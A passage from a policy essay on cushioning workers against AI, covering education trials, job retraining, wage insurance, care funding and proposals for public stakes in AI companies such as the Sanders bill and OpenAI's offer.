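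Li and colleagues measured learning with supervised exams that students took without AI. The instructors had built practice quizzes, coaches that ask questions, and simulated clients for students to interview, but Li and colleagues could not tell which of these helped. Most of the courses were in applied science and mathematics, so the result may not carry over to English or history.

Human support matters elsewhere too. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils left to use the platform alone never used it, even with time set aside for it. Adding a person to encourage them increased use by only a few minutes a week and did not improve results, so supervision alone is not always enough. In Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities, teachers also decided what the AI was used for.

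AI can instead support the teacher. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested software that suggests what human tutors could say next during a lesson. Pupils whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, or 9 points if their tutor had a low rating. The software cost about $20 per tutor per year. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, it is a levelling tool because it helps weaker tutors most.

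### Retraining workers who lose their jobs

In 1962 the American government began offering Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, including paid training and longer unemployment benefits. An official evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that participants were earning less than similar laid-off workers four years later, partly because they had spent so long out of work while training. Benjamin Hyman (2018) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing workers whose applications went by chance to lenient government investigators with those whose applications went to stricter ones. The first group earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

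Training programmes that focus on one industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and three co-authors (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train low-paid workers for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology. Participants' earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34 percent, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations.

Several differences may explain the gap in results. Industry programmes start from jobs that employers are trying to fill, teach skills that other employers recognise, and help with problems such as transport or childcare. They also screen applicants and turn many away, so their success may not extend to everyone who loses a job. Finally, they serve low-paid people, for whom a decent job is a large raise, whereas a steelworker who joins TAA has often lost the best-paid job in town.

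AI makes it harder to choose which industry to train people for. One of the successful programmes, Per Scholas, trains people for computer support, and software agents can now do much of that work. A programme that chooses its courses with employers every year can adjust, but its past graduates still have to find other work.

### Wage insurance and portable benefits

Chao notes that only 26 percent of Americans who were unemployed in 2022 had applied for unemployment benefits since leaving their last job. She proposes raising that share, separating health insurance from employment, and creating an income floor for displaced workers. She also cites the economist Jacob Leibenluft's lesson from trade policy that help must arrive quickly, match the size of the disruption, and give workers some choice.

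Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could receive half of the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they did not claim covered the cost. But in a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, offering a similar payment to randomly chosen laid-off workers only slightly increased the number who found full-time work.

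Wage insurance pays only people who find another job. It suits a bookkeeper who can become an office manager, but would do little for workers if AI lowered the value of most skills.

Portable benefits belong to the worker, and each employer or platform pays into the same account. In 2024 DoorDash, a food delivery company, began a trial in Pennsylvania that adds 4 percent of a courier's earnings to a savings account. A courier who earns $20,000 a year would get $800, while an average employer health plan for one person costs more than $9,000 a year. Unions worry that companies will offer such accounts to avoid giving couriers employee rights.

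### Paying for care

Governments can also pay for more work that AI is unlikely to do soon. The United States had about 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2024, and official forecasters expect 17 percent more by 2034. Their median pay was $34,900. Public insurance pays for much of this care, so the government could raise aides' wages by paying providers more and requiring them to pass the money on. Raising each aide's pay by $5,000 a year would cost about $22 billion a year. Chao suggests using tax revenue to support good jobs in health care, childcare and skilled trades.

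Expanding care also lets relatives take jobs, but the quality of the care matters. In 1997 Quebec introduced childcare at five Canadian dollars a day. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan (2008) found that employment among mothers with partners rose by almost 8 percentage points. They also found that children became more anxious and aggressive, and linked this partly to the care itself.

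Insurers' payment rules steer technology in home care, as they do for scan reports. Paying for an aide's visit encourages tools that let the aide do more during it, such as checking a wound, while paying for remote monitoring encourages sensors that replace the visit.

### Does a cushion accept the technology as it is?

Critics object that safety nets let companies decide the direction of technology while the public pays for the consequences. Chao warns that cash payments should not become a justification for displacing workers or a substitute for consulting them. Political evidence gives this worry some support. Yotam Margalit (2011) found that voters punished presidents less for trade-related job losses where more of the affected workers had received Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). When aid calms voters, governments face less pressure to change the policy that caused the losses.

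Income security that lets people go without a job for a few months makes them freer to refuse a bad one, or to support a strike over how their employer uses AI. The way unemployment benefits are funded can also discourage layoffs. American states charge employers higher unemployment tax when more of their former workers claim benefits. But each state caps the rate, so a company already paying the maximum owes nothing extra for further layoffs. A higher cap would make replacing workers more expensive and help pay for their benefits.

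## Public stakes in AI companies

A public stake in AI companies would pay people as part-owners, whether or not AI had harmed them, while unemployment benefits go to people who have already lost a job. Shares with votes might also give the public some influence over what the companies build. The government could hold the shares itself or put them in a public wealth fund. Schena (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 wanted the government to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to such a fund.

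### OpenAI's paper of April 2026

The fund is only one of the proposals in OpenAI's 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The first half, on the economy, proposes new taxes, a shorter working week, subsidised access to AI, help for workers who want to start companies, a say for workers in how managers use AI, and faster construction of power lines. The second half, on risk, calls for audits of advanced models, reports of serious incidents, a stronger federal testing centre, and ways for the public to influence how models behave.

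The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. It would invest in both AI developers and companies that use AI. That breadth matters because, if competition makes AI cheap, much of the gain may go to users such as banks and hospitals. Citizens could receive the returns directly. OpenAI left open the hardest question, which is who would pay into the fund.

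The main criticism is that OpenAI is proposing the terms of its own regulation. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and suggested that the industry spend its lobbying money on passing such policies instead.

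OpenAI presents the ideas as a starting point for others to change through the democratic process, and had received more than 400 responses by June. In 2024 it argued that rules for the most advanced models belonged in federal law, so it could consistently oppose a state bill while supporting similar measures nationally. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI left the fund so vague. Lucia Velasco, a former UN official quoted by Goldman, thinks the paper deserves attention even though OpenAI is "the most interested party".

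### Rival designs

| Proposal | Stake | Control | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, June 2026 | 50 percent of large AI companies | Votes and board seats | Everyone, through payments and public services |
| Trump administration, June 2026 | No figure | Undecided | Children's investment accounts or a national fund |
| OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5 percent of each leading American developer | Unclear | Households |
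| Anthropic's policy papers | No figure | Some influence over the industry | Citizens, through a fund or personal accounts |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make companies pay a tax in their own shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so each old share would represent half as much of the company as before. The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in yearly sales from advanced AI models, AI chips, data centres or robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them. Seven commissioners, chosen by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would manage the shares.

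Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 may be more willing to pass it, but the president could veto it. The transfer might also be unconstitutional. The blog post *Wind of change* argues that taking half of a company's equity without compensation breaches the Fifth Amendment. Calling the transfer a tax may help defend it in court, though no court has ruled on a tax like this one.

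On 5 June, Trump endorsed the general idea of public stakes in AI companies, telling reporters that the public could become partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His advisers disagreed about the design. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

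In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 percent of the company if other developers did the same. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's March funding round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Tom's Hardware noted that no other developer had agreed to take part. The Fulcrum describes Altman's plan as a one-time fund that would sell its shares over ten years, though other reports do not mention this. Neither the administration nor the companies appear to have announced a deal since.

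Anthropic has written favourably about national funds with stakes in AI. It has also proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI affects their income, with priority for those in jobs exposed to AI. Dario Amodei has mentioned such accounts alongside taxes, which he also supports.

Stock-market listings make some of these plans easier because they put a public price on the shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, gave SpaceX shares to the Trump Accounts of about two million children, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, and OpenAI expects to list in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Amazon, Google and other investors already owned large parts of Anthropic by then, so a government that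 waits for a listing has to buy at a price that includes years of expected growth.

The British Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. Britain would find it much harder than the United States to demand shares, because the most valuable AI companies are American. Buying 5 percent of Anthropic would cost about $70 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each person in Britain, and a 5 percent annual return would pay each of them $50 a year.

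### What the stakes would pay

An American fund might hold stakes in only Anthropic and OpenAI, which are together worth about $2.25 trillion. The Sanders bill would cover many more companies. Its official summary puts half their combined value at $7 trillion, so together they are worth about $14 trillion. The table divides the yearly income from each stake among 340 million Americans.

| Companies in the fund | Public stake | Value of the stake | Per person at a 5 percent payout | Per person at a 1 percent payout |
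|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 percent | $113 billion | $17 | $3 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 50 percent | $1.13 trillion | $166 | $33 |
| All companies in the Sanders bill | 5 percent | $700 billion | $103 | $21 |
| All companies in the Sanders bill | 50 percent | $7 trillion | $1,029 | $206 |

Sanders's estimate of about $1,000 a year assumes the 5 percent payout. But his fund could not sell shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. Large technology companies usually pay out less than 1 percent of their market value each year, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". A fund that sold a few shares each year could pay more, as long as the shares kept their value.

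The better argument for a public stake is that it works like insurance. If AI took over most paid work, AI companies would probably be worth far more, so the payments would grow as wages fell. If the companies in the Sanders bill became ten times as valuable, a 5 percent stake would pay about $1,000 per person a year at the higher payout, though that would not replace a lost salary.

Alaska has made such payments since 1982, through a yearly dividend to residents from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue around the world. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found no effect on total employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' spending created local jobs, which may have offset any fall in the number of people who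 wanted to work. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016) estimated that the dividend kept about 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year.

However, the dividend is not a secure income, and its size remains a political decision even though the public owns the assets. It fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and politicians have argued over its size almost every year since.

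### Whether ownership steers

Non-voting shares only distribute the proceeds, as a profit tax does. Even with voting shares, a fund that cared only about returns would choose the automatic scan reader over the nurse's guide, because in the earlier example the reader earned $100 million and the guide $80 million.

Votes add limited influence, because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but don't choose products. A 5 percent holder usually cannot elect even one director. Ordinary shareholders have especially little power at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share, and that a trust will take over once enough of them have left. The Sanders bill would require half of every class of shares, presumably including Class F. With exactly half the votes, the fund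 could block a proposal but would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has the most experience with small stakes. It holds about $2 trillion, mostly in foreign companies, and owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. It votes at thousands of shareholder meetings a year and publishes its votes beforehand. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 percent of the votes cast supported the package. The fund can also sell its shares in companies it considers unethical, which may embarrass them, but it then loses its right to vote.

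The United States took 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025 in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The deal gave it one way to influence the company's direction, the right to buy another 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business. The stake has been profitable so far. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), in a strong market for all chip companies.

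A board seat gives the public information and a chance to argue before the company decides. But there is little evidence that worker directors in Germany changed which machines companies bought. American directors have a legal duty to serve the company and its shareholders, but the Sanders bill would let the fund's directors put worker welfare and public safety first, even when this cost shareholders money. If they chose the nurse's guide, the company would lose $20 million in profit, half of which belongs to the public. Investors would expect such choices and pay less for the shares, so the fund would probably be worth less than $7 trillion.

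A golden share gives a government a veto over specified decisions, so it can steer a company without owning a large stake. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. It lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad. Within months, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City works in Illinois after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the veto.

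With a similar share in an AI company, officials could stop it from releasing a dangerous model or selling software for a banned use. They could not easily make it build a good guide for nurses, because a veto can only block what managers propose. Sanders likewise emphasises the public's "ability to stand up and say no". A law can also forbid such actions, and it applies to every company and allows an appeal to the courts. A golden share is faster, since officials can act on a case that lawmakers did not foresee.

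### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that profits from AI may regulate it less. Axios pointed out that OpenAI's offer came while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. If a safety delay cut a developer's value by $20 billion, the government would lose $1 billion with a 5 percent stake and $10 billion with a 50 percent stake.

A 5 percent stake adds less to this conflict than critics suggest, because the federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Unlike the tax, though, a stake ties the public to particular companies, and if 340 million people received a yearly payment from a few developers, they might resist any rule that reduced it. State ownership may have slowed regulation in Japan, where the law requires the government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco and restrictions on indoor smoking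 came late. Tobacco farmers and tax revenue may also explain the delay.

In the Washington Examiner column *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026), Donald Kimball argues that a government with stakes in AI companies would also have a reason never to let them fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could repeal that rule or find the money elsewhere.

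Ma (2026) replies in *AI needs its own sovereign fund* that a well-designed fund can separate ownership from regulation. Canada's public pension fund keeps its assets legally separate from the government's budget, and its board, not politicians, appoints the managers. Changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government, as the Hoover Institution explains. Such rules reduce political pressure without ending it. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended its fund's ethical exclusions during a review, after the government warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

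Returns may also disappoint. CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, fears that talk of a public fund will push up the price of already overpriced shares and let billionaires sell them to taxpayers. This is a strong objection to buying shares with public money, as Britain would have to do, but a weaker one when companies hand over shares for free, since the public hasn't paid for them. Even then, a fall in share prices could hurt schools and clinics if their budgets came to depend on the fund.

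Stakes also invite favouritism, because officials who bargain with companies one by one can reward friends and punish critics, as they can with subsidies. David Sherman of the computing company io.net told Axios that a stake in one developer would amount to a government "stamp of approval". The administration had already taken shares in at least ten companies through separate deals, according to Quartz (2026). In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models while its officials were discussing stakes in the industry, and Mueller thought the controls could become a way to press for equity.

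A law that took the same percentage from every developer above a fixed size would prevent most of this. Sanders and OpenAI both favour a common percentage, though they disagree by a factor of ten about what it should be. Non-voting shares and independent managers would further limit political interference, but they would remove most of the public's power to steer the companies.
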